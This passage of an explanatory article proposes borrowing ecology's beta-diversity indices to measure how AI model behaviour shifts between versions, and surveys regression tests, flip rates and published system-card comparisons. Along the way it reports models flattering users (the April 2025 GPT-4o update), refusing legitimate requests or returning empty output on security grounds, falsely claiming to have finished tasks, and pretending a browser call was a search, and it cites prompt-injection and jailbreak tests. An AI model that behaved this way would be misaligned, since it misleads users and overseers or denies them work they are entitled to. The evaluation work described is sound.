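# Measuring how much an AI model's behaviour changed between versions with ecological diversity indices

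## What beta diversity is and how it could describe a model

In ecology, beta diversity is how much the mix of species differs between places, or in one place between two dates. The ecologist Robert Whittaker introduced the term in 1960, along with terms for the diversity within a single place and across a whole region, and ecologists have since developed many ways to calculate it. The calculation needs only counts of things sorted into kinds. Replies from a large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, can be sorted and counted this way, so beta diversity could in principle measure how much a model's behaviour changes when its developer modifies it.

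An updated model can behave differently even if its test score stays the same. Suppose a shop runs its customer service on a language model, and the new release answers 91% of a set of test questions correctly, the same share as the old one. The new release might still ask for an order number before it helps, or turn down refund requests that the old one passed on to a human. The score measures how often replies met one standard, so it doesn't show how much the replies changed. Developers have the same problem when they compare checkpoints, the copies of a model that they save at intervals during training, or when they fine-tune a model by training it further on a narrower set of examples.

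### Behaviour as a distribution

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the software around it draws one at random, so the same prompt can lead to a different reply on every run. Settings outside the model's weights affect this draw. A higher temperature makes the probabilities more even, and a top-p threshold discards unlikely tokens before the draw. *Richness Is Not Evenness* (Srivastava, 2026) presents the proof that raising the temperature always lowers the chance that two draws of the next token give the same token, unless all tokens were equally likely to begin with. Two users who run the same weights at different temperatures therefore see different behaviour, so a "version" has to mean the weights together with the system prompt (the standing instructions the model receives),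 the sampling settings and the reasoning setting.

A model version gives every possible reply to a prompt some probability, and that distribution is the version's behaviour on the prompt. Comparing distributions over whole replies is impractical because a long reply hardly ever recurs word for word, so an evaluator can sort replies into behaviour categories instead. If 100 replies to one prompt include 70 direct answers, 20 clarifying questions and 10 refusals, the estimated probabilities of the three categories are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1.

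Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025) did this on a large scale in *What and Whose Knowledge?*. They prompted 27 systems on 155 topics, using 200 templates per topic, then split the 1.7 million replies into 70 million separate claims and grouped claims with the same meaning. They used each group's share of the claims as its probability. Their "species" were assertions about the world, but refusals or apologies could be treated the same way.

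### Alpha, beta and gamma

In the summary that Legendre and De Cáceres (2013), in *Beta diversity as the variance of community data*, give of Whittaker's scheme, alpha is local diversity, gamma is the diversity of the region, and beta is the differentiation among sites. Whittaker's own index of 1960 was a ratio:

β = γ / α

Here γ is the number of species in the region and α is the mean number of species per site.

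Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, explain the scheme to machine-learning readers with two forests that have the same number of trees and the same 50 species. In the first, every plot contains all 50 species, while in the second, each plot contains only one, which varies between plots. Gamma, the number of species in the whole forest, is 50 in both. Alpha, the number of species per plot, is 50 in the first forest and 1 in the second, so Whittaker's ratio of gamma to alpha gives a beta of 1 for the first and 50 for the second. Beta here is the number of completely distinct communities that would yield the same alpha and gamma.

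Other ecologists subtract instead of dividing, and many weight each species by its abundance, so that losing a common tree counts for more than losing a rare one. *Bayesian inference on beta diversity via feature allocation models* (2026) notes that ecologists have not agreed on a best measure. The choice of index matters enough to discuss separately.

Legendre and De Cáceres also distinguish two meanings of beta diversity. Turnover is change in one direction along a gradient, such as time, while variation is difference among sites in no particular order. A model update is turnover because the new version replaces the old, whereas differences among chatbots from rival companies would be variation.

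### From forests to replies

The translation is short enough to set out in a table.

| In an ecological survey | In a survey of model behaviour |
|---|---|
| Species | Behaviour category, such as "refuses" |
| Individual tree or animal | One reply |
| Site | One prompt, or one version with its prompts pooled |
| Abundance of a species | Number of replies in a category |
| Second survey of the same sites | New version run on the same prompts |

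A "site" can be either a prompt or a version, and the two choices give different numbers. Beta diversity measures how strongly one version's behaviour depends on the prompt if the sites are prompts, and how much the update changed behaviour if the sites are versions. Pooling replies across prompts can hide a change completely. Suppose the old version always answers prompt A and always refuses prompt B, and the new version does the reverse. Refusals make up half of the pooled replies for both versions, so any index computed from the pooled shares shows no change, even though behaviour on each prompt has reversed. To detect this, an evaluator has to compare the versions prompt by prompt.

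Software testers have already borrowed from ecology. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) treats automated testing as a search for species, with each test input as an individual and the program's space of possible inputs as the community. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) describes the species as the program's observed behaviours and allows one input to belong to several species. The scheme is meant to estimate how much of a single program's behaviour testers have yet to discover, which concerns diversity within one community. Because one prompt to a language model can produce many behaviours, applying the scheme to such models would mean treating each reply, rather than each prompt, as the individual.

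The analogy with ecology is weakest in how species are defined. Behaviour categories come from the evaluator, whereas oaks exist before anyone surveys them, even if botanists argue over where one species ends and the next begins. *A survey of diversity quantification in natural language processing* (Estève, de Marneffe and colleagues, 2025) contrasts fields that count a few fixed categories, such as 12 religious and political orientations in sociology, with language research, where categories like word sequences or sentence clusters emerge from the data and can number more than 200,000. The choice of categories can greatly change beta diversity. Two versions may look identical if the only labels are "answers" and "refuses", but the same replies may show large turnover if the labels distinguish fifty styles of answer. A beta value therefore means little without its list of categories, and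 two values are comparable only if they use the same list. A reply can also fit several labels at once, such as a refusal that opens with an apology, whereas a tree belongs to one species.

Beta also depends on which prompts someone chooses, because a prompt set is a selection of questions, whereas a plot in a forest is a piece of the forest itself. If an update changed only medical advice and the prompt set has no medical questions, beta will be close to its minimum.

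As long as a model version remains available, an evaluator can draw another thousand replies from it under the same conditions. An ecologist cannot repeat a forest census this way, because the next one takes place in another year and in other weather. The evaluator can also compare two sets of replies from the same version to learn how large an index gets from chance alone.

### Equal variety with nothing in common

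It is tempting to skip beta, measure the variety of each version's replies, and take the difference. The two commonest indices for this purpose are Shannon's and Simpson's. With p for the share of each category,

H′ = −Σ p ln p

D = 1 − Σ p²

Shannon's H′ is higher when there are more categories and when the shares are more even. Simpson's D is the probability that two randomly drawn replies belong to different categories, and rare categories affect it less than they affect H′.

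Suppose an old version's replies to complaints fall equally into four categories: apology, refund offer, request for an order number, and referral to a human. The new version's replies fall equally into four others: refusal, quotation of the policy, change of subject, and request to call later. H′ is ln 4, about 1.39, and D is 0.75 for both versions, so neither index changes even though the versions have no category in common. Whittaker's ratio does reflect the change, because the pooled replies cover eight categories while each version covers four, which gives 8/4 = 2, the highest value possible for two versions. If the update had changed nothing, the ratio would have been 4/4 = 1.

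The lack of a gap in alpha between two versions is no evidence of stability, because the formulas for H′ and D use only the shares, so shuffling the category labels doesn't change the result. If two versions truly differ in alpha, their distributions must also differ, so a gap is evidence of change, though a poor guide to its size. An evaluator should worry most about the case where a version that gives nearly the same reply every time is replaced by one that is just as repetitive but gives a different reply, because alpha is low for both versions even though every user notices the change.

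### What researchers have measured so far

Published studies that use ecological indices to compare model generations have mostly compared alpha diversity. *More Aligned, Less Diverse?* (Gude, Santos-Ríos and colleagues, 2026), for example, compared an older and a newer group of models. The older group was LLaMA in four sizes, Falcon 7B and Mistral 7B, all from before October 2023. The newer group was Qwen 2.5 in three sizes, Llama 3.3, a later Mistral 7B and GPT-4o. Every model wrote opening paragraphs for *New York Times* articles, starting from the headline and the first three words. A hand-built computer grammar of English then parsed the text and assigned each construction and each word to a type. The researchers treated these types as species and computed Shannon and Simpson indices for each model and for two samples of the newspaper's own prose, one from 2023–24 and one from 2025.

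The journalists' prose hardly changed between the samples. The newer models used less diverse sentence constructions than the older ones. The drop in diversity was larger for word types, where the older models had been more diverse than even the journalists. Punctuation also became much less diverse.

It is hard to say how much of this drop comes from the change in model generation. The older models were base models, which only continue a text, while the newer ones had undergone instruction tuning, which is further training to follow requests. The newer models were also prompted differently, with instructions to act as a professional journalist and write one paragraph of several sentences. Other work suggests that instruction tuning alone could produce a drop. *Know Thy Reasoner* (2026) compares training variants within the Qwen, OLMo and Nemotron families, with up to 32 replies per question,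 and reports that replies were most spread out for base models and less so for instruction-tuned ones. The newspaper prose stayed stable, which makes a general shift in news English an unlikely explanation, but this does not separate the effect of the models' age from the effects of their tuning or prompts.

Even without the confound, the Shannon and Simpson values would not measure how far apart the generations are, because each describes only one model's text. Gude and colleagues do report that personal pronouns are more typical of the older models, and adjectives and common nouns more typical of the newer ones. A beta index on the same counts would express this difference in composition as a single number.

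Wright and colleagues found the opposite trend. Across successive instruction-tuned releases in the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and OpenAI families, the diversity of claims rose over time in every family except Qwen. Both findings can be true, because a newer model might use fewer sentence constructions and still make a wider range of claims. A statement that diversity fell is therefore incomplete unless it names the categories counted. The results of Wright and colleagues are also still alpha values, so they don't show whether a newer release repeated all its predecessor's claims and added more, or replaced most of them.

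Alpha diversity can rise by one measure while falling by another. Srivastava trained GPT-2, a small model from 2019, on its own output for nine rounds and measured every generation with the same sampling settings. In one condition, the last generation used 24% fewer distinct words than the original in samples of 13,000 words, yet the chance that two randomly drawn words matched had dropped by nearly half. Rare words had disappeared, while the most common ones made up a smaller share of the text. The generations are successive versions of one model, as in an ordinary update, but the study reports the diversity of each generation and not the overlap between them.

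A search of preprints in early December 2026 found no study that uses a beta-diversity index to judge successive versions of one model, though one may exist in a journal or a company's internal report. *More Is Not More* (2026), which studies the diversity of opinions in simulations with language models, does cite the ecological literature on splitting diversity into alpha and beta. Researchers also use some of the tools of beta diversity under other names. Among 188 papers on language technology that measured diversity, Estève and colleagues found more than 20 cases in which researchers compared a set of texts with a reference set, sometimes with the Jaccard index that ecologists use for shared species. They doubt that such measures should count as diversity and suggest that "difference" may be the better word, but difference is what someone evaluating an update wants to measure.

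The nearest published use of beta diversity itself is by Schaeffer and colleagues, who tested a claim that language models all answer alike. They collected 50 metaphors on each of twelve topics from each of fifteen models and converted every reply into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts of similar meaning close together. With equal numbers of replies per model, the total spread of the embeddings divides exactly into a part within models and a part between them, which is the beta diversity. The total was about 0.341 and the part within models about 0.191, which leaves 0.150, or 44%, between models. The fifteen models included Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro, but the beta value covers all fifteen together and does not measure the distance between one Gemini release and the next.

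## How model updates are tested today

Developers commonly check an update with a regression test, a fixed set of checks that they rerun after each change to find what has become worse. The practice comes from ordinary software, where a programmer who fixes one function reruns the old tests in case the fix has broken another. With a language model, the checks are prompts, and someone has to decide which replies to each prompt are acceptable.

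### The steps of a regression test

The evaluator first fixes a set of prompts, so that the questions can't account for any difference in results. A rule or a judge then marks every reply. The rule might be a program that runs generated code against test cases or checks whether a reply is valid JSON, a data format that other software can read. A person or another language model can judge qualities that no simple rule captures, such as tone. The evaluator then compares the marks with the previous version's and blocks the release if they fall below a threshold chosen in advance.

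Developers can have reason to rerun the test even when the model is the same. Zhou (2026) points out in *Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software* that behaviour can also shift when a developer edits a prompt template or updates the documents the model draws on, even if the surrounding application's code is unchanged.

Companies that build on someone else's model need such tests too, because the provider may change the model without announcing it. In *Test Before You Deploy*, Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026) use the example of an assistant that writes database code. They group the prompts by what could go wrong and set a separate threshold for each group: more than 95% of the database code must pass its tests, all JSON output must follow the required format, and no reply may fail a security check. Separate thresholds prevent better code from making up for broken formatting.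 But the thresholds are fixed, so a new version still meets the one for database code if its pass rate falls from 99% to 96%.

*Alteron* (Hossain, Chowdhury and Fuad, 2026) instead measures the drop from the previous version. The tool is for classifiers, which sort texts into categories. It takes labelled sentences and makes an altered copy of each, for example with stray spaces or a typing error that shouldn't affect the answer. It also stores the accepted version's predictions on these pairs. When a new version arrives, the tool runs it on the same pairs, keeps only those whose original sentence both versions classified correctly, and calculates how much the pass rate on the altered copies has changed. If the rate has dropped too far on a check that the developers marked as serious, the tool returns an error code that stops the automated release.

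An accepted version becomes the baseline for the next comparison. Several small drops, each within the threshold, could therefore add up to a large one without stopping a release. An evaluator can guard against this by also comparing each new version with a much older one.

### Average scores and flips

The simplest result to compare is the average score, but it can stay the same when individual answers change. If an update turns 50 right answers into wrong ones and 50 wrong answers into right ones on a 1,000-question test, a model that scored 80% before the update will still score 80%.

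| | New version right | New version wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 750 | 50 |
| Old version wrong | 50 | 150 |

A question whose outcome differs between the versions is a flip. It is a negative flip if the answer went from right to wrong and a positive flip if it went the other way. With n⁻ negative flips, n⁺ positive flips and N questions,

change in accuracy = (n⁺ − n⁻) / N = (50 − 50) / 1,000 = 0

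flip rate = (n⁺ + n⁻) / N = (50 + 50) / 1,000 = 10%

The two accuracy figures alone show only that the flip rate is between 0% and 40%. Each version gets 200 questions wrong. There are no flips if both versions miss the same 200 questions, and 400 flips if no question is missed by both.

Published flip rates may also use different denominators. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) counts negative flips as a share of the questions the old version got right. In this example, that is 50/800, or 6.25%. The same 50 flips are 5% of all 1,000 questions.

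The flip rate compares the two versions prompt by prompt, so it reveals changes that cancel out in pooled counts. But it measures only whether each reply was right. Among the 150 questions that both versions got wrong, the old version might have invented answers where the new one admits that it doesn't know. The flip rate misses that difference, though users would care about it.

Sheng and Lu studied flips in five updates within the Qwen, Llama, Mistral and Gemma families, all with models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. They also included the larger jump from Llama 2 to Llama 3 as a boundary case. The tests covered multiple-choice questions, mathematics and programming. Each of the five updates raised average accuracy by 4 to 20 percentage points but still produced negative flips. On the problems kept for analysis from HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, the old versions had solved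 between 43 and 125. The new versions failed 10 to 17 of these, so every update lost at least 8% of the old successes. Both versions always chose the most probable token, so random sampling doesn't explain the flips.

The main aim was to predict which answers would flip. An answer was more likely to go wrong when the update had changed the model's probabilities a lot on that question, but only in some cases. For multiple-choice questions and easier mathematics, the new version's confidence in its own answer was usually the best predictor. Measures of how far the probabilities had moved added information more often for harder mathematics and code, but no measure was best for every task or every update.

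The predictions were also of limited use. When the researchers simulated sending the riskiest 10% of requests back to the old version, only one of the cases they single out gave a clear net gain, 1.8 percentage points on HumanEval. This is because switching back repairs some negative flips but also loses some of the new version's improvements. So high beta diversity between the two versions' replies to a prompt is a reason to read the replies, but not good evidence that they have become worse.

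### Checks on format and robustness

A program that parses a model's reply as JSON may crash if the reply opens with a friendly sentence, even if the data after it are correct. Chishti and colleagues looked for such failures in seven of Anthropic's Claude models, from Haiku 3.5 to Opus 4.6. They wrote 25 prompts on authentication, data validation and structured output, ran each three to five times through the web interface, and checked the replies against requirements such as "code only".

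Database and authentication functions stayed stable, while tasks with structured output changed more. Sonnet 4 wrote JavaScript instead of Python in one task, and Opus 4.5 wrapped its output in an extra layer of metadata. For a prompt with missing data, Haiku 3.5 produced the JSON, but Sonnet 4, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.6 returned empty JSON, citing security concerns. Any of these changes could break an application that worked with another version.

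The study shows that such changes occur, but it is too small to show how often. Some of its comparisons are also between a small and a large model rather than between a model and its successor. In one case, a function from Sonnet 4 passed every test and then failed one the next day. The researchers take this as a hint that Anthropic had made an undisclosed change, but with at most five runs per prompt, chance is an equally plausible explanation. They report that identical prompts sometimes passed in one run and failed in another, and they leave open how many runs are enough.

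An older comparison shows how much the result can depend on the scoring rule. In 2023 Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou compared the March and June snapshots of GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. As Chishti and colleagues recount, the share of its generated code that ran directly fell from 52% to 10%. Many readers took this as proof that GPT-4 had become worse at programming. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor objected that the June snapshot had started to put formatting marks around its code. Replies with these marks could not run unedited, so they were scored as failures even if the code inside was correct.

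They had a similar objection to a test that asked GPT-4 whether a number was prime. The first version of the study used only prime numbers, so a model that switched from nearly always answering "prime" to nearly always answering "not prime" appeared to have lost an ability it may never have had. The behaviour did change in both tests, and the formatting marks mattered to anyone who fed replies straight into another program. The mistake was to treat a change in behaviour as a loss of skill. Labels such as "bare code" and "code with formatting marks" would have described the change without implying that the model had become less capable.

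Robustness can also get worse while accuracy improves. Hossain and colleagues tested the tool Alteron on four successive versions of a classifier from the BERT family, an older type of language model. The first was the original, and the others came from retraining, distillation (training a smaller model to imitate a larger one) and quantisation (storing the model's numbers less precisely). Across 81 comparisons, Alteron flagged 16 regressions, 11 of them serious enough to block a release. All 16 involved superficial changes to the text, such as spacing, capital letters or typing errors.

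In the most striking case, where the task was to judge how two sentences relate logically, retraining raised accuracy from 46% to 73%. But among the 7,513 examples whose original text both versions had classified correctly, the share still classified correctly after extra spaces were inserted fell from 69% to 45%. Distillation caused the most regressions and quantisation only one, but there was only one example of each kind of update, so this is weak evidence about the methods in general. Testing a classifier is also easier than testing a chatbot, because a classifier's output is already a label from a fixed list.

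### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, and finished the next day. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. By Sunday 27 April the company could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

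OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update passed the company's review. OpenAI ran tests on fixed datasets, which covered areas such as mathematics, coding, chat performance and personality. Safety tests dealt mostly with malicious users, and expert staff also tried the model by hand. Finally, OpenAI ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users and comparing their reactions with those of other users.

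The results on the fixed datasets generally looked good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like the new version. Some of the expert testers, however, said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. They were concerned about tone and style, but nobody had explicitly asked them to look for sycophancy, and none of the tests required for a release tracked it. OpenAI was researching related problems, such as emotional reliance, but had not yet made this work part of the release process. The company trusted the good results over the testers' unease and released the update, which it later called the wrong decision.

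OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes had each looked beneficial alone but had together made the model more sycophantic. One of them rewarded the model during training for replies that users had marked with a thumbs-up. Such ratings can favour agreeable replies, and OpenAI believes that the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. The A/B test also used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so a version that pleased users too much would do well on it. In its first, shorter statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI had already admitted to focusing too much on short-term feedback.

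After the rollback, OpenAI began adding sycophancy tests to its release process. It also committed that problems with personality, reliability, deception or hallucination (invented facts) could block a release, even when A/B tests look good. It promised to give more weight to hands-on testing, let some volunteers try certain updates early, and announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations.

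A sycophancy test can detect the same fault next time, but not one that nobody has thought to test for. A broad count of behaviours might help find such faults. If OpenAI had sorted replies from both versions by tone, it might have measured the difference its testers sensed before anyone had identified flattery as the problem. The labels would still have needed to separate flattering replies from merely friendly ones. OpenAI's account gives no scores, so outsiders can't tell how large the difference would have been.

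### Comparisons in system cards

Developers now publish many comparisons between versions in system cards, which describe how they tested a model before release. For GPT-6 Astra, released in 2026, OpenAI reports regression tests with jailbreaks (prompts that had got around a model's safety training) from earlier rounds of testing. OpenAI also requires a model to pass an alignment evaluation, which checks for unwanted behaviour, before its staff can use it. According to OpenAI, Astra responds more safely to difficult requests than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, but doesn't refuse harmless requests more often.

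An update that reduces one fault often increases the opposite fault. When Anthropic compared Claude Sonnet 5 with Sonnet 4.6, it found much less sycophancy but slightly more "wet blanket" replies, which are too discouraging, dismissive or moralising. In tests of cybersecurity requests to Anthropic's coding tool, Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably but also refused more legitimate ones. A developer who measured only sycophancy and responses to malicious requests would have missed both regressions.

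Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes the broadest comparison, an automated audit of Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model released in September 2026. An investigator model talks to the model under test in about 4,100 sessions, based on some 2,100 mostly handwritten scenarios. A separate judge model then scores every session on several dozen dimensions, even where the behaviour being scored could hardly occur. The absolute scores therefore depend on the mix of scenarios, and Anthropic considers them useful mainly for comparing models.

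Mythos 5.1 showed slightly more misaligned behaviour overall than Claude Opus 5 and less than Mythos 5, but these overall levels combine changes in opposite directions. Mythos 5.1 was somewhat more willing than Opus 5 to cooperate with misuse and to believe users' claims of authorisation that it couldn't verify, but it was less likely than earlier models to ignore explicit constraints or falsely claim that it had finished a task. Similarly, Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Mythos 5's level of misaligned behaviour was close to that of Opus 4.8, but the two models could still have misbehaved in different ways.

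The net score on a test of factual knowledge can hide a change in behaviour. When Anthropic tested Mythos 5.1 on factual questions, answered from memory, the model declined to answer less often than Mythos 5 had. It gave more correct and more incorrect answers, and its net score was slightly lower, within the margin of error. Reporting separate counts of correct answers, incorrect answers and abstentions would show the change.

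A small change in a score near the top of its scale can also hide a large change in the failure rate. The commentator thezvi notes in *GPT 5.5* that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 96.3% on a test of resistance to prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material the model reads, down from 99.8% for GPT-5.4-Thinking. The score fell by only 3.5 percentage points, but the failure rate rose from 0.2% to 3.7%, roughly eighteenfold. Thezvi also argues that 99.8% is too high for the test to have been realistic, so the failure rates are weak evidence about real attacks.

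Some comparisons are hard to interpret because the system around the model also changed. Anthropic noticed that Fable 5.1 might distort users' requests slightly more often when it passed instructions to subagents, the copies of itself that it launches to handle parts of a task. The company had also changed its safeguards and the subagents' instructions, and it acknowledges that these changes could explain the difference. To attribute a change in behaviour to the new weights, an evaluator has to keep everything else constant.

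Anthropic also describes changes in words. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that testers found the November models communicated more clearly than earlier ones. *Prompting Claude Fable 5.2*, a guide for developers, lists behaviours that may need new instructions, such as ending a turn before the work is done or repeating existing code instead of merging it. An evaluator could use these descriptions as behaviour categories and count how often each appears in replies from both versions.

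### Counting changed outcomes

Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026), in *RADE*, propose a statistic that comes close to such a count. They sort the system's response to each request into an outcome type, such as answering, abstaining, passing the request to a human or authorising an action. Their measure of drift is the probability that a request's type differs between two successive versions:

D = Pr[g_old(x) ≠ g_new(x)]

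Here g gives the outcome type for request x. If 30 of 1,000 requests change type, the estimate of D is 3%. The researchers recommend testing every update on a permanent set of prompts and on a fresh set that reflects changes in what users ask. They propose estimating D on the permanent set. If it is positive, they recommend inspecting the affected requests, because a changed outcome may be an improvement. The proposal is conceptual, and they report no experiment with it.

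Unlike a flip rate, D doesn't require anyone to decide which reply is right. Abbas and colleagues acknowledge that D can't detect a change in an answer's content if its type stays the same. With their example types, a flattering reply and a blunt one both count as answers, so D could have stayed at zero throughout the GPT-4o episode.

D also treats each request as having one fixed outcome per version, which is often untrue of a language model. If a version answers a certain request in 70% of runs and refuses it in 30%, two runs of that same version disagree with probability 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.42. An evaluator who ran each version once could mistake this disagreement for the effect of an update. It is safer to sample many replies to each request and compare the share of each outcome, because the shares become more stable with more replies.

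## Turning replies into a table of counts

To compare how often two versions show each behaviour, an evaluator first has to count their replies in a table with a row for each version or prompt and a column for each behaviour category. Each cell holds the number of replies in that category. The table below is an invented example that later calculations will also use, with its rows and columns swapped to make it easier to read.

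| Behaviour category | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Complies | 700 | 640 |
| Complies with a caveat | 180 | 120 |
| Refuses | 80 | 150 |
| Asks a question | 30 | 80 |
| Flatters | 8 | 0 |
| Invents a source | 2 | 5 |
| Threatens the user | 0 | 4 |
| Falsely claims to have acted | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 1,000 | 1,000 |

Each reply gets one label, and the more unusual behaviour takes precedence, so a reply that complies and flatters the user counts as flattery. The new version complies less often, refuses more and asks more questions. It no longer flatters, but four of its replies contain threats. These counts depend on the evaluator's choice of prompts, sampling settings, categories and labeller.

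### Choosing and weighting the prompts

If the evaluator wants to know how much change users will notice, the prompts should resemble what users ask. For *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI took a uniform random sample of users' messages from recent ChatGPT conversations. They kept each conversation up to the sampled message and had the new model write the next reply. Common requests appear in such a sample about as often as in real use, so every prompt can have the same weight.

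The researchers compared this method with using difficult prompts, which OpenAI had collected because they had made earlier models misbehave. Over three updates in the GPT-5 series, the rate of some kind of disallowed content changed at least 1.5-fold after release in 13 cases. The random sample predicted the direction of the change in 12 of them, and the difficult prompts in 7. Difficult prompts are still useful for finding rare failures, but they are a poor guide to how ordinary behaviour has changed. Across all 20 categories tracked for GPT-5.4, however, the random sample's forecasts were no better overall than assuming that the rates of the previous model, GPT-5.2, would continue.

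Evaluators outside the company can't see private conversations. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) tried a public substitute, WildChat, a set of conversations that users agreed to share in 2023 and 2024. Using about 100,000 of these conversations, they predicted real rates of misbehaviour to within a factor of about three on average. The predictions were much worse for six categories involving longer tasks and tool use, such as lying about tools, because WildChat consists mostly of short chats.

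An evaluator may also include more prompts of one kind than users would send, to get enough replies to study. The share of each category then needs weights:

share of category k = Σᵢ wᵢ pᵢₖ

Here pᵢₖ is the share of replies to prompt i that fall into category k, and the weights wᵢ add up to 1. Suppose half of the test prompts but only 5% of real requests are medical, and a version refuses 40% of medical prompts and 5% of the others. The unweighted refusal rate is 22.5%, but the rate users would experience is 0.05 × 40% + 0.95 × 5% = 6.75%. Some corrections for small samples need whole numbers of replies, so it is best to keep the raw counts for each prompt and apply the weights afterwards.

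### Drawing the replies

Both versions should answer the same prompts with the same system prompt, temperature, top-p threshold, reasoning setting and length limit, unless the update itself changes one of these. *QuantiBias* (Ferrara, 2026) shows how much these settings can matter. It compares Qwen3.6-27B and Gemma-4-31B with compressed versions of each, using prompts that invite the model to repeat a stereotype. On one set of prompts, with reasoning off, no compressed Qwen version's rate of endorsing stereotypes was more than 2.6 percentage points above the original's. Turning reasoning on lowered the rate by 9.5 to 15.1 points in every Qwen version tested both ways, but by at most 1.8 points in the Gemma versions. A comparison of one Qwen version without reasoning to another with it would mostly have measured the effect of the setting.

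The length limit also matters. The most compressed Gemma version reached the limit of 4,096 tokens in 57% of its answers to the same prompts. This cut many answers short, which is largely why the version seemed to ignore the stereotype more often than the original did.

Differences between the test environment and the real product can have a similar effect. Williams and colleagues predicted that in 1.7 of every 100,000 replies, GPT-5.4 would use its browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. The actual rate was 35.2 per 100,000. They attribute most of their largest errors, including this one, to such differences.

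With a fixed number of replies, the evaluator also has to choose between using more prompts and collecting more replies per prompt. *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) reports relevant figures from nine models that answered 497 prompts five times each, with a judge rating how useful the answers were. The prompt accounted for 44% of the variation in the ratings, and differences in the models' overall ratings accounted for 7.4%. Another 24% came from some models doing better on particular prompts, and 25% from differences between repeated answers by the same model.

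When both versions answer the same prompts, the 44% largely cancels out of the comparison. The error that remains in an average difference comes from the last two parts. With P prompts and R replies to each, it has a variance proportional to

0.24 / P + 0.25 / (P × R)

For 1,000 replies per version, this variance is 0.00145 with 200 prompts and 5 replies each, and 0.00505 with 50 prompts and 20 replies each. The second design has nearly twice the standard error, so using more prompts with fewer replies each estimates an overall change more precisely. These figures come from usefulness ratings of different models, and successive versions of one model may differ less from prompt to prompt.

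One reply per prompt is still too few to show which prompts changed. In the same study, a single answer from each model identified the best model for a prompt only 69% of the time. Haase and Gonnermann-Müller (2026), in *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, also warn against single samples. In their creative tasks, differences between repeated runs of the same model accounted for 11% of the variation in originality and 34% of the variation in the number of ideas. Ferrara's five replies per prompt are a reasonable compromise.

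Evaluators should collect and store enough replies while both versions are available. When Schaeffer and colleagues wanted to repeat part of their metaphor study with a slightly different prompt, the providers had already withdrawn two of the fifteen models.

### Labelling the replies

The evaluator should settle the categories before the final count. Otherwise they could, even unintentionally, draw the boundaries in a way that makes the update look larger or smaller. Williams and colleagues first searched the new model's replies for unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour, added any they found to their list, and then froze the instructions for the model that did the labelling. The trial replies used to develop the categories should come from both versions, because a list based only on the old one could miss new kinds of behaviour.

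Even a careful list will miss something, so it needs an "other" category, and someone has to read what ends up there. Ferrara's study lacked one. Its labels covered whether an answer endorsed the stereotype, reported it as other people's view, rejected it, stated a documented statistic, went along with the request, or did not engage. But some heavily compressed versions just repeated the opening of the article they were supposed to continue. One of the two judges, Claude Sonnet 5, labelled 134 of these repetitions as endorsements, although the words came from the prompt. Ferrara then gave repetitions their own category, and in one version they made up 53% of the answers. An evaluator who adds a category at this stage has to relabel all replies from both versions.

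The labeller shouldn't know which version wrote a reply. According to *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations* (2025), false author names shifted language models' preferences between texts by up to 50 percentage points. The evaluator can remove the version names and shuffle the replies from both versions together.

Hiding the models' names doesn't remove every bias. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) reports that models judging medical answers favoured their own even without seeing who wrote them, and that revealing the names slightly reduced the bias. A labeller other than the two versions being compared is therefore safer, ideally one from another company.

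The labelling model must also stay the same. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, had older and newer versions of three models score the same research proposals. The newer Qwen was more lenient by about a third of a standard deviation. The newer Mistral gave 93% of the proposals the same score, although it wrote a different justification for each. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) found that the severity of models' essay marking shifted in all five updates it examined. If an evaluator labels the old version's replies in March and the new version's in September, using whatever model is current each time, they could mistake such a shift for a change in the tested model's behaviour. Storing the replies and labelling both sets together avoids this.

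### Replies with several labels

If a reply fits more than one label, the evaluator can handle it in several ways, and they give different tables.

A precedence rule, as in the invented example, gives every reply one label. The counts then add up to the number of replies, which keeps the statistics simple, but when a reply fits more than one label, the less important ones are lost. The evaluator can instead give common combinations their own categories. *Stress-testing model specs reveals character differences among language models* (Zhang, Sleight and colleagues, 2025) did something similar by separating complete rejections, firm rejections with an explanation, and soft rejections with alternatives. Combined categories keep more information, but their number grows quickly if many labels can occur together.

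An evaluator can also count every label, but long replies with many labels then have more influence than short ones, and the labels within a reply are not independent observations. Giving each of a reply's m labels a weight of 1/m solves the first problem but not the second. An evaluator who wants to study behaviours one at a time can avoid both problems by recording whether each label appears in each reply, but these yes-or-no counts don't produce a single set of shares that add up to 100%.

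Dividing by the number of labels instead of the number of replies can change the percentages considerably. In their metaphor study, Schaeffer and colleagues labelled each of the 750 replies about time with whatever it compared time to. Some replies offered several metaphors, so there were 1,229 labels. "River" appeared in 80.5% of the replies but made up 49% of the labels.

### How the categories affect the result

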